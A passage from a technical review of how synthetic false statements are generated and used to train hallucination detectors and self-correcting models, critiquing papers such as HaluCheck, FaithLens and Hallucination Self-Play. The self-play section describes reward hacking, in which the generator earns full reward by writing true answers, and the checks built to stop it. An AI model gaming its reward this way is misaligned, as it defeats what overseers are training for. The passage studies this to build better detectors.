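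A model can also start from a real error and correct it. In *RAG-HAT*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo explain the errors marked in RAGTruth and regenerated each explanation until its verdict matched the human label, though a matching verdict does not guarantee a sound explanation. They trained a detector on the results and gave its descriptions of errors to GPT-4 Turbo to guide it in rewriting flawed answers. They then ran the detector on each rewrite and repeated the step if it still found a hallucination. Each original and its rewrite formed a preference pair, with the rewrite as the preferred answer. The falsehoods in these pairs are realistic, but any error the detector misses ends up in the preferred answer.

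### Learning how fakes are written

If one model writes all the false statements and the true ones come from elsewhere, a detector can learn to recognise that model's style instead of checking facts. The false statements may be longer or more formal, or may use certain phrases more often. A detector that relies on these differences may score well on such data, but it would fail on a real hallucination, which has the same style as the true sentences around it.

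Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, designed a pipeline to reduce this problem. They started from 1,000 good responses in each of three sets of conversations, mostly about films, books and music. A model read the responses in batches, listed style features such as tone and length, and merged the lists into a handful of guidelines. The generator received these guidelines and an error pattern, given as a short description with one example, and wrote three candidates per pattern for each response. The same model, prompted as a judge, scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for being both hallucinated and plausible, and the pipeline kept the best.

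Fakes written with the style guidelines were 7% to 12% closer to the good responses than fakes written without them, averaged over three measures of distance between collections of text. Style matching had a modest effect on detectors. A detector trained without it lost two to three points of F1 when tested on style-matched fakes, while one trained with it scored about the same on both kinds of fakes. Removing the error patterns did much more harm. Detectors trained on free-form fakes, which were written without those patterns, were nearly perfect on similar fakes but lost 11 to 15 points on fakes from the full pipeline.

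However, two thirds of the fakes by Xie and colleagues follow patterns whose example contains no falsehood. In the examples given to the generator, a user asks what "3x" means in the song title "Yeah 3x". The good response names Chris Brown as the singer and 2010 as the year, and admits to not knowing the meaning. The "inconsistent entity" example falsely changes the singer to LeBron James. The "nonsensical" example, which only omits the admission, and the "irrelevant" one, which explains that 3x means three times in mathematics, are both true. Xie and colleagues deliberately allow patterns beyond the usual meaning of hallucination, so a detector trained on their fakes learns to spot poor replies, which is useful but different from detecting false statements.

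A stricter way to remove style cues is to keep the claim fixed and change the source document. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small fact-checking model trained partly on data made this way. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into individual facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, then writes a document containing all the sentences. It writes a second document with one sentence left out and checks that the fact no longer follows from the remaining sentences. The same claim appears once as supported and once as unsupported, so its wording does not indicate the label. The documents may still contain cues, since the unsupportive one includes less information.

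### Scoring how hard a falsehood is

MiniCheck scores how likely a document is to support a claim, from 0 to 1, and normally counts claims above 0.5 as supported. *Teaching with Lies* (Pandit, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) uses this score to measure how hard a false answer is to detect, and treats answers that score higher against their context as harder.

Carefully written falsehoods from MedHallu, a set of medical questions, had higher mean scores than ordinary wrong answers that a model had given to the questions. The means were 0.391 and 0.248 in the hard tier, and closer in the easy tier, at 0.303 and 0.282. On a question about whether induction chemotherapy has a role in treating a cancer of the upper throat, a flat denial scored 24%, while a specific claim about preventing the cancer's spread in early-stage patients scored 43%.

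Half of the curated hard items scored below 0.294 on MiniCheck, so it would reject most of them at its normal cut-off.

A high score may also mean either that the falsehood is a good one or that the "false" statement is supported and has the wrong label. Pandit and colleagues drop items below 0.25 as too poorly grounded but set no upper limit, so they keep the items most likely to be mislabelled. When they also discarded everything above 0.75, their detector did worse, which suggests that many high-scoring items are useful. However, the test items come from the same two datasets as the training items and could contain the same mistakes, so someone should read the highest-scoring items before training on them.

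### One claim, five corruptions

Here is an invented source: "The Tarn Bridge has twelve cables. At the bridge's only inspection, in 2019, the engineer Ana Ruiz found rust in three cables. Ruiz suspects that road salt caused it."

It supports the claim "In 2019 Ana Ruiz found rust in three of the Tarn Bridge's cables and suspected road salt." Each correction below restores that sentence.

| Corruption | Corrupted claim | Label | Correction |
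|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | In 2019 Tom Hale found rust in three of the Tarn Bridge's cables and suspected road salt. | Contradicted | Change "Tom Hale" to "Ana Ruiz" |
| Number | In 2019 Ana Ruiz found rust in five of the Tarn Bridge's cables and suspected road salt. | Contradicted | Change "five" to "three" |
| Relation | In 2019 Ana Ruiz found rust in three of the Tarn Bridge's cables and ruled out road salt. | Contradicted | Change "ruled out" to "suspected" |
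| Unsupported addition | In 2019 Ana Ruiz found rust in three of the Tarn Bridge's cables and suspected road salt, so the town closed the bridge. | Not in the source | Delete "so the town closed the bridge" |
| Overstated certainty | In 2019 Ana Ruiz found rust in three of the Tarn Bridge's cables and proved that road salt was the cause. | Not in the source | Change "proved that road salt was the cause" to "suspected road salt" |

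The clause about the town closing the bridge may be true, but the source gives nothing to replace it with, so the right response is to withdraw it. Every name and number in the overstated claim is correct, so a detector that only matches these against the source will miss the overstatement.

Suppose the generator, asked for a number error, writes that Ruiz found rust in "a quarter" of the cables. The claim is supported, since three of twelve is a quarter, but a filter that looks for identical phrases keeps it as a falsehood because the wording has changed. If the first sentence of the source is missing, the same claim becomes unsupported.

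### Checks before training

A checker other than the generator should confirm that each generated statement is false. For faithfulness errors, it is best to compare the altered fact with only the few sentences relevant to it. The *MiniCheck* pipeline does this because GPT-4 judges a fact more accurately against a short text than against a whole document. The checker should also differ from the model that scored the difficulty, or that model's errors will be mistaken for hard negatives.

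Each falsehood also needs a true partner that matches it in topic, length and authorship. If a model wrote the falsehood, the same model should paraphrase the true version. To test for leftover style cues, researchers can train a classifier on the claims without their sources. Nothing in the bridge sentences shows whether Ruiz or Hale did the inspection, so the classifier should be right about half the time on new examples of this kind, if half of them are true. If it does better, it is predicting the labels from the wording. The result is harder to interpret for claims about the real world, because the classifier may be using facts it has already learned.

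A detector that flags everything gets an even higher F1 when fakes outnumber true statements. Xie and colleagues' datasets contain three fakes for every good response, which raises that score to 0.86 and makes their trained detectors' average of 0.94 less impressive. There should also be both true and false statements for every error type, task and source model. Otherwise the detector can use these attributes as clues to the label, as it can in RAGTruth.

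The last step is to decide which data to keep out of training. All versions of one source should go on the same side of the train-test split, or the test set will contain near-copies of training items. At least one whole error type should also appear only in the test set. For instance, a detector could be trained on the first four corruptions of the bridge claim and tested on overstated certainty as well. In one of Xie and colleagues' datasets, F1 on entity errors fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when the training data contained none, a weakness that a random split would have hidden.

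## Training a detector on fixed and on adapting false statements

A detector can learn from a fixed set of false statements or from a generator that changes as the detector improves. A fixed set requires fewer resources, and people can check it before training starts. But the detector eventually learns all it can from the set, including any accidental features that reveal the labels. An adapting generator keeps producing new falsehoods, but nobody reads most of them before the detector trains on them.

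### Preference pairs, from easy to hard

HaluCheck (2025) was trained on a fixed set of false statements. Its developers are the researchers who used MiniCheck to rank false medical answers by difficulty. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, by DPO on 17,000 preference pairs. Of these pairs, 9,000 came from MedHallu and 8,000 from HaluEval, an older and more general benchmark that covers question answering, dialogue and summaries.

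The false answers in *MedHallu* had already been tested on other language models (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). A language model received a medical question, the relevant study abstract and the correct answer, and wrote a wrong answer of about the same length. Three other models then compared the two answers without seeing the abstract and picked the one they judged more accurate. The pipeline kept wrong answers that fooled at least one of the three, and classed those that fooled all three as hard. If repeated attempts fooled none of them, it kept the attempt most similar to the correct answer and classed it as easy. This selection is adversarial, but the three judges never improved, so the dataset reflects what fooled small models in early 2025.

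Many of the "false" answers in MedHallu may not be false. The category "misinterpretation of question" makes up 76% of MedHallu. In its defining example, the question is whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the answer is only that the vitamin plays a role in immune function and collagen synthesis. That is true but doesn't answer the question. A detector trained on such answers, or on many of the fakes by Xie and colleagues, learns to spot poor replies rather than false statements.

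HaluCheck uses the standard DPO loss, with the true answer as the preferred one and the false answer as the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(β[δ<sub>θ</sub> − δ<sub>ref</sub>]), where the margin δ<sub>θ</sub> is the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one under the model in training, and δ<sub>ref</sub> is the same margin for the frozen copy. HaluCheck's developers set β to 0.1.

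Suppose the frozen copy gives the true answer a log-probability of −40 and the false one −38. Its margin is −2, so the false answer is more probable. The model in training starts out identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69. If training moves the two values to −36 and −48, the new margin is 12, the bracket is 14, and the loss falls to 0.22. If training instead moves them to −45 and −60, the loss falls further, to 0.17, even though the true answer is then about 150 times less probable than at the start.

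The loss also scales the update from each pair in proportion to 1 − σ(β[δ<sub>θ</sub> − δ<sub>ref</sub>]). This factor is 0.5 at the start of the example, 0.2 once the bracket reaches 14, and below 0.01 at a bracket of 50. The model learns almost nothing from pairs it already separates widely, so a set of easy falsehoods soon stops being useful.

As written, the algorithm trains the model to give true answers a higher probability than false ones, but a detector must judge whether a single answer is true. Training will improve the model's judgment only if that preference carries over to this task. Such pairs are more obviously suited to making a model write fewer falsehoods. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses them this way and reports that a variant of DPO reduced one model's hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4%.

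HaluCheck's developers sorted the pairs by MiniCheck score. Training began with falsehoods that the source barely seems to support and ended with those it seems to support well, an order called a curriculum. The 3B model reached an F1 of 0.759 on MedHallu and 0.753 on HaluEval with the curriculum, compared with 0.694 and 0.631 with randomly chosen false answers. Accuracy on MedHallu fell from 78.2% to 71.7% when the developers replaced the curated falsehoods with ordinary wrong answers.

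### How much HaluCheck improved

The developers report these results for the 3B model:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MedHallu, F1 | 0.499 | 0.759 |
| HaluEval, F1 | 0.726 | 0.753 |
| Three test sets absent from training, mean accuracy | 54.6% | 59.2% |

The large gain on MedHallu is probably mostly an artefact of comparing HaluCheck with a baseline that didn't see the source text. Pandit and colleagues tested the untrained 3B model, which scored 0.499 with only the question and answer, and 0.734 with the source text as well. According to its developers, HaluCheck's prompt includes the source text. If so, the fair comparison is with 0.734, and training added 0.025 instead of 0.26.

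HaluCheck's remaining advantage is mainly a reduction in false alarms. On a test where half the answers are false, the published F1 and precision imply that the untrained model with the source text catches about 70% of false answers and flags 20% of true ones. HaluCheck catches 69% of false answers and flags 13% of true ones. The figures are not perfectly comparable, because Pandit and colleagues used all 10,000 MedHallu items and HaluCheck's developers used 1,000 of them.

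The HaluEval gain may be even smaller. The developers report an F1 of 0.753, but their precision of 0.857 and accuracy of 0.767 imply an F1 of 0.733 on a balanced test. Their comparison of training sets also lists 0.733 for the same model. If that figure is correct, the improvement over 0.726 is negligible.

That comparison also shows that the learned skill can be narrow. The 3B model trained only on MedHallu scored 0.627 on HaluEval, well below the untrained model's score. Trained only on HaluEval, it scored 0.793 there but 0.675 on MedHallu, below the score of the untrained model given the source text. Training on both sets avoided the worst of these losses but produced a lower HaluEval score than training on HaluEval alone.

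### A high F1 without a skill

The 1B model's results show how misleading F1 can be. With the curriculum, its F1 on MedHallu was 0.664, up from 0.528 with randomly chosen falsehoods, and the developers say the curriculum made this small detector competitive. But its precision was 0.511 and its accuracy 0.527, barely better than chance. Flagging every answer as hallucinated would have given a slightly higher F1 of 0.667. The published figures imply that the model flagged about 95% of the false answers and about 90% of the true ones.

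The 3B model clearly does better than that, but MedHallu offers another shortcut. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, noticed that many of MedHallu's true answers make sense only alongside the study they came from. For example, the true answer to a question about cell death in lace plant leaves refers to "our findings", while the false one asserts that mitochondria act through calcium channels. A panel of three language models classed 510 of the 1,000 true answers in one MedHallu subset as dependent on the study. One of those models classed only 71 of the false answers the same way.

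HaluCheck's developers tested their models on this subset. A rule that flags every self-contained answer would catch 927 of the 1,000 false answers and wrongly flag 490 true ones. Its F1 would be 0.77, higher than HaluCheck's 0.759, although it would check no facts. Its accuracy would be lower, at 72% against HaluCheck's 78%. HaluCheck misses far more falsehoods than the rule would and raises far fewer false alarms, so it can't simply be following this rule. But its training pairs came from the same pipeline and probably contain the same cue, and its score doesn't show how much the model depends on that cue. Farrow and colleagues dropped all 510 affected pairs before running their own experiments.

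### A fixed set with written explanations

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, got much more out of fixed data. FaithLens is a detector with 8 billion parameters that reads a document and a claim, reasons step by step, writes an explanation for the user, and then gives its verdict. Its raw material was 52,000 existing examples that had labels but no explanations. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, supplied the reasoning, the explanation and its own verdict for each. Three filters reduced the examples to 28,000:

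- An example had to have a label that matched DeepSeek's verdict.
- The explanation had to make the correct label more probable to the small model about to be trained.
- The example, when placed in the prompt as a demonstration, had to help that model with at least half of a varied set of other cases.

Matching labels removes many annotation mistakes, but it also removes any hard example that DeepSeek gets wrong. Si and colleagues added the last filter partly because this would leave too many easy cases.

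After fine-tuning on this data, FaithLens went through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses for each claim, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. A response earns one point for the right verdict, one for the right format, and one if its explanation lets an untrained 8B model reach the right verdict. The third point is a clever way to grade explanations automatically, though an explanation could also earn it just by stating the verdict firmly.

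Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on twelve sets of claims, eleven of which make up the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for false claims and the F1 for true ones. This measure is harder to inflate because a detector that flags every claim as false gets an F1 of zero on true claims, and so a macro-F1 of only 0.33 on a balanced test.

FaithLens averaged 86.4 out of 100, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2. The untrained 8B model scored 56.3, and fine-tuning it directly on all 52,000 labels raised its score to 79.1. Removing the filters lowered FaithLens's score to 81.2, and removing reinforcement learning lowered it to 82.6. Checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

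The training data were fixed, but part of them came from ANLI, a collection that human writers built over several rounds by writing statements to fool the best model of each round. A fixed set can therefore include statements that were adapted to earlier models, so fixed and adapting data are less distinct than they seem.

### A generator that learns from the detector

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, automated that contest. A generator and a detector start as copies of the same small model and take turns improving. One round works as follows:

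1. Before the first round, the detector learns from people. Yang and colleagues fine-tune it on RAGTruth's human labels. If the detector is to write out its reasoning, the base model first reasons about examples, and the detector learns only from attempts that reached the right verdict.
2. The generator receives questions and passages from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Its instructions are to write a fluent, confident answer that contradicts the passages or adds something they don't support.
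3. The detector, frozen for now, judges each answer ten times. Its verdicts can vary because sampling involves chance. The generator earns more the less often the detector succeeds, and reinforcement learning makes its high-earning answers more probable.
4. The improved generator is frozen in turn and writes a new batch of answers. The previous detector scores them, and Yang and colleagues keep those from which it can still learn.
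5. The base model writes an equal number of faithful answers, using only the passages. A filter compares these with HotpotQA's correct answers and removes the wrong ones.
6. The detector trains on the mixture by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. The next round starts from the two updated models.

Yang and colleagues took all the faithful answers from the base model. HotpotQA's own correct answers would have been more reliable, but they are usually only a few words long, so a detector could have recognised them by their length. The detector could still partly learn to recognise the generator's style, because the false answers come from a generator that drifts further from the base model each round. The published ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) don't examine this.

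### The generator's reward

If the detector catches *k* of 10 attempts, the generator's reward is

$$r(k)=\begin{cases}0 & k=0\\[2pt] 1-k/10 & k\ge 1\end{cases}$$

The generator's reward is 0.7 when the detector succeeds 3 times and 0.1 when it succeeds 9 times. If the detector never succeeds, the reward is 0, because a statement that always fools it may be too hard to learn from or may not be false.

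The generator does best by writing claims that the detector catches occasionally. If each verdict is independent and correct with probability *p*, the expected reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. This is highest at about 0.70, when *p* is 0.23. A claim that the detector catches half the time earns about 0.5 on average.

The generator can also earn rewards for true statements under the same formula, because the detector sometimes raises false alarms and each one counts as a successful detection. Suppose the detector flags a true answer 10% of the time. The chance of no flags in ten attempts is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%, so the expected reward is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. A falsehood that the detector catches 70% of the time earns only 0.30. Without a separate test of falsity, the generator would therefore earn more by making true statements.

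### When the generator tells the truth

This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. The first of Yang and colleagues' two defences withholds the reward from answers that are probably true. One of its checks uses a language model to judge whether the generated answer mentions the same entity as HotpotQA's correct answer, even under another name.

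The check is easy to run because HotpotQA supplies the answer, but it doesn't establish that the generated answer is false, since an answer can avoid the correct entity by saying nothing definite. The second defence therefore penalises evasive answers. For example, one HotpotQA question asks for the year of death of the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy. Replying that this was William Crookes, a prominent chemist of the mid-19th century, is evasive because it gives no year, while replying that Crookes died in 1905 is a usable falsehood.

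The entity check probably also limits the kinds of falsehood the detector is trained on. An answer that gives the right year but invents a detail about the funeral is a faithfulness error, but the check would remove it because it mentions the correct entity. Such unsupported additions are common in real output, so the remaining falsehoods are likely to include too many wrong final answers and too few correct answers with invented details.

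To test the defences, Yang and colleagues removed them separately and together. They ran each version of the generator on 500 new questions and read ten of its answers by hand:

| Version | False answers among ten read | Answers with a positive reward | Their average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defences | 9 | 91 of 500 | 0.288 |
| No penalty for evasion | 7 | 277 of 500 | 0.333 |
| No falsity checks | 0 | 500 of 500 | 1.000 |
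| Neither | 0 | 500 of 500 | 1.000 |

Without the falsity checks, the generator gave up on falsehoods altogether and earned full marks for true answers.

The average of 1.000 can't come from the formula above, which never exceeds 0.9 and is zero for an answer that the detector always accepts. Most likely, removing the checks also removed the rule for zero successes, leaving a reward of one minus the success rate. In that case, the experiment shows that the generator needs some restraint, but not how much the entity check contributes by itself.

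The hand-read samples are also very small. The drop from nine false answers to none is too large to be chance, but the difference between nine and seven could easily be. For the complete system, nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. Each training stage uses 10,000 samples, so if half of them are supposedly false answers, even a 90% rate would leave about 500 true answers labeled as false.

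The defences also leave most of the generator's answers unusable for training, since only 18% of the complete system's answers earned a positive reward. The average reward of 0.288 means that the detector already catches the usable answers about 71% of the time.

### Results on RAGTruth

Yang and colleagues first tested self-play on RAGTruth's three tasks. The scores are F1 for whole responses, averaged over the tasks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

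| Detector built on Qwen2.5-7B | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No written reasoning** | | | |
| Fine-tuned on human labels | 80.6 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| After one round of self-play | 81.0 | 80.1 | 80.5 |
| **Written reasoning** | | | |
| Fine-tuned on its own successful reasoning | 79.6 | 59.1 | 67.4 |
| With reinforcement learning on human labels | 79.6 | 63.1 | 70.1 |
| After one round of self-play | 77.1 | 69.9 | 72.9 |
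| After two rounds | 77.5 | 70.8 | 73.8 |
| After three rounds | 77.2 | 72.4 | 74.3 |

Self-play added 1.6 points for the detector without written reasoning, almost entirely because it caught more hallucinations. A version built on Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.1 points, though its precision fell by one point. Both gains are modest, but the detectors had already trained on RAGTruth's human labels, and the synthetic answers still helped them detect real errors.

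The reasoning detector gained 6.9 points in total. Reinforcement learning on the human labels could have produced about 2.7 of these, so 4.2 points is a better estimate of what self-play contributed. Each round added less than the one before, with gains of 0.9 points in the second and 0.5 in the third.

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the reasoning detector, at 74.3, almost matches GPT-4o with written reasoning, at 74.5. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was already old when they made the comparison, and their own plain detector scored higher, at 78.9, before any self-play. Written reasoning makes a verdict easier to inspect, but here it came with lower accuracy. Some of the plain detector's advantage may come from quirks of RAGTruth, whose labels correlate with the model and task behind each response. A detector trained directly on those labels can easily learn such correlations.

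The reasoning detector improved most on business descriptions, although all the synthetic falsehoods were answers to questions. Its F1 on them rose from 68.5 to 81.4, mainly because recall rose from 55% to 77%. Yang and colleagues present this as strong generalisation across tasks, but part of the gain comes from flagging more often on a task where most responses contain a hallucination. In the full collection, 69% of the descriptions contain one, so a detector that flagged every description would have an F1 of around 80. The trained detector is far from doing that, with a precision of 86%. On summaries, where hallucinations are rarer, F1 rose from 65.8 to 70.5.

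### Results on other sources, and the frozen generator

Yang and colleagues ran a broader test on the eleven datasets of LLM-AggreFact, using a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The test included their most informative control, in which they kept the generator frozen as the original base model and gave the detector the same total amount of reinforcement learning.

| Macro-F1, average of eleven sets | Adapting generator | Frozen generator |
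|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| After round 1 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| After round 2 | 84.4 | 73.6 |

After one round, the detector trained with an adapting generator is ahead of the one trained with a fixed generator by half a point, which could be noise. In the second round, the detector with the adapting generator improves slightly, while the one with the fixed generator loses almost ten points and ends well below where it started. Extra reinforcement learning alone therefore can't explain the improvement over two rounds.

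The size of the fall is surprising. If the frozen generator's falsehoods had only become too easy, progress should have stalled, because an item barely changes the detector when every attempt at it earns the same reward and none beats the group's average. Something in the stale data must have made the detector worse. Mislabelled items may have come to dominate training, since a good detector still "fails" on these after it has learned to classify the rest. Another possibility is that the detector overfitted to the base model's way of writing falsehoods. Losses averaged about 15 points on the four summarisation sets and 7 on the others, which fits a detector becoming too specialised in short answers to questions.

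The control clearly shows that a second round of training on unadapted false statements is dangerous. It is weaker evidence that adapted statements help because they target the detector's weaknesses, since they may have helped simply by being different from the earlier ones. Introducing a second fixed generator, built on another model, in round two would distinguish between these explanations.

The gains from self-play were also uneven. Over the two rounds, eight of the eleven sets improved, one was unchanged, and two declined. The largest decline, from 93.5 to 88.1, was on the set drawn from RAGTruth, the source of the detector's original human labels. Without that set, the average rose from 81.4 to 84.0. Self-play therefore made the detector better on average on unfamiliar sources and worse on the familiar one. This helps a general-purpose detector but hurts a company whose own labelled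 data resemble the text its detector will check.

### Self-play against stronger fixed data

Yang and colleagues describe their method as working without external supervision, which is true only in the sense that no stronger model writes explanations for the detector to imitate. The method still needs human-annotated RAGTruth labels to make the first detector good enough to act as a judge, and HotpotQA's correct answers for the falsity checks. A laboratory without either would have to find replacements. The entity check also would not work on open-ended text such as summaries, which have no single correct answer to compare against.

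On the same eleven sets, FaithLens averages 86.8, GPT-5.2 86.4 and the self-play detector 84.4. FaithLens had a larger base model and explanations from DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, so its lead over self-play doesn't show that fixed data are better. Si and colleagues also trained a Qwen2.5-3B version, which averaged 83.4 on their twelve sets. That is close to the self-play detector's score at a similar size, although the base models and test sets differ slightly.

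An adapting generator is most justified when good labelled data are scarce and a team either has no stronger model to write explanations or has one whose licence forbids training on its output. If the team can obtain carefully filtered fixed data, training on them for one pass currently produces a better detector. Of these options, the frozen-generator result weighs most heavily against continuing to train on the same generator's output.

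## Teaching a model to correct its own false statements

A detector can flag a false statement but not repair it. The model that wrote the statement is the obvious candidate to do so, but models often leave mistakes in their own answers that they would readily correct in a user's message. Training a model to repair mistakes that researchers insert into its text helps much less with the mistakes it makes itself. Training on the model's own errors works better, although most of the evidence for this comes from mathematics.

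### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests models by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui inserts the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had written it, then lets the model continue. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, the failure can't be due to lack of knowledge.

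The self-correction blind spot is the relative shortfall between the two conditions:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1-\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}$$

On trivial questions, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 79.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 13.6% of the time when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot on these questions, the relative drop in accuracy, is 1 − 0.136/0.797, or 83%. The average blind spot over 14 open models and three sets of problems is 64.5%.

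This does not mean that models miss 64.5% of their own errors. A model that corrects 10% of users' errors and 4% of its own has a blind spot of 60%, although it misses 96% of its own. The underlying accuracies are more informative:

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as which letter follows A | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
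| School word problems with an inserted mistake | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder problems with mistakes from real model output | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Mistral Small recovered from 4.2%.

All 14 models answered without reasoning at length first. Models that do reason first had a small or negative blind spot. After an error in its own reply, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% with reasoning switched off and 89.4% with it on. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the 64.5% figure mainly applies to an older kind of model.

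The two conditions also differ in whether the model has to write a new reply. It does when the error is in a user's message, and it can then solve the problem from scratch, but when the error is in its own reply, that reply already contains an answer and looks finished, so the model may stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate this effect from the effect of who made the error.

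Most importantly for hallucination, the models had not made the inserted errors themselves. Tsui therefore also collected errors that small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors as if a user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. On factual errors, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 4 of 76 and Llama-3.1-8B corrected 14 of 130. The models evidently knew enough to catch these few. They may not have known the right answer to the others, or may have failed to use what they knew.

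Changing who appears to have made a statement therefore shows that the model can correct many more inserted errors than it otherwise does, but only a few more real factual errors. This difference is not very surprising, because an inserted error is often one that the model would not have made.

### Why a model needs to be told to wait

The last column of the table shows the results when Tsui adds the word "Wait" after the error. This shrinks the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also help, though less. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these results can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

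Tsui's explanation is that ordinary training data contain almost no examples of a writer stopping to revise. People prefer polished answers, and synthetic data reflect that preference. In five public fine-tuning sets, the median example has no correction markers, which are words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians are 30 and 170.

To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, more than 98% of them from outside mathematics. The blind spot fell by 76% on average. On the school word problems, the model's accuracy after an error in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

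Most of the 76% improvement is real, but part of it arises because the fine-tuned model became worse at correcting users' errors on two of the three problem sets. This makes the measured blind spot smaller without any gain in self-correction. On the trivial questions, for example, accuracy after a user's error fell from 79.7% to 67.8%. The reported blind spot on those questions is 9%, but it would have been 22% if that accuracy had not fallen.

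Tsui also looked for the blind spot in the model's activations. Averaging the difference between the two conditions' activations at the last token of the error gives a direction that encodes whose turn the text belongs to. Subtracting a multiple of this direction at one layer raised Llama's accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely moves the activations along this direction, so it must work in another way.

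Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical theory of the blind spot. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state. At each step of generation, a matrix describes how the disturbance passes to the next step, and the product of these matrices gives its effect over the whole text. The spectral radius ρ of this product is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, disturbances die out when the product acts repeatedly, and if it is above 1, some of them grow. Their main theorem is that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They estimate ρ at 1.22 and 1.31 for two ordinary models, whose blind spots exceed 60%, and at 0.74 and 0.81 for two reasoning models, whose blind spots are below 10%.

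The theory does not explain why "Wait" triggers correction. According to a second theorem, a word triggers correction if its relative push on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). For ρ = 1.31 this threshold is −0.13, so any word would trigger correction. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous when ρ is at least 1, but under their main theorem a blind spot exists only in that range. They reproduce Tsui's result by setting ρ to 0.95, where there should be no blind spot to remove.

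The proof of the main theorem has a more basic problem. It treats a user's error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance in its internal state, but in the experiment Tsui inserted both errors as fixed text. The estimates of ρ may still be a useful diagnostic, but the training data are a much better supported explanation, because the behaviour changed when Tsui changed the data.

### Practising on inserted errors

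If models lack examples of self-correction, the easiest remedy is to write some. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) borrowed a technique from self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on good driving gradually drifted onto the lane boundary. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the model to steer back.

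The equivalent for text is error-injection fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues take a correct worked solution and replace one step with three: a wrong version of the step, an admission of the mistake, and the original step. They exclude the wrong version from the loss, so that training does not make the model more likely to write it. The model still reads the wrong step, however, and learns to predict the admission and the repair that follow. Their example is 1234 × 5678:

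| Step | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|
| 1234 × 8 = 9,872 | Yes |
| 1234 × 7 = 8,638 | Yes |
| 1234 × 6 = 7,404 | Yes |
| 1234 × 5 = 6,170 | Yes |
| 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252 | No (inserted error) |
| "Ah! I made a mistake" | Yes |
| 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252 | Yes |
| 96,252 + 740,400 = 836,652 | Yes |
| 836,652 + 6,170,000 = 7,006,652 | Yes |

The inserted error imitates a carrying mistake. The ten-thousands column adds up to 9 (8 plus a carried 1), but the program that inserts the error treats the sum as 10.

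Wu and colleagues trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four inserted errors, which they designed to match the mistakes they had seen such models make. For comparison, they also trained the same models on correct solutions only.

The method improved accuracy only a little. The gain on multiplication was less than 5 points. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 gained roughly 10 points, while gemma-3 did not improve.

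### Real errors are harder to notice

To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off right after the first error and let the trained models continue. Some of the errors came from the injection program, and others were real errors made by the models that had trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Recognised inserted errors | Recognised real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
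| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Models also often recognised an error and then repeated it. In the best case, Qwen2.5 on multiplication, the share of errors repaired fell from 99% for inserted errors to 40% for real ones. Wu and colleagues count a repetition of the original error in a quarter of these failures, but they also write that a model that recognises an error without repairing it almost always repeats it, which would put the share nearer 63%.

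The test checks for recognition only in the next step, so a model that notices the error later gets no credit. This strictness alone does not explain the gap, because the same rule applied to inserted errors.

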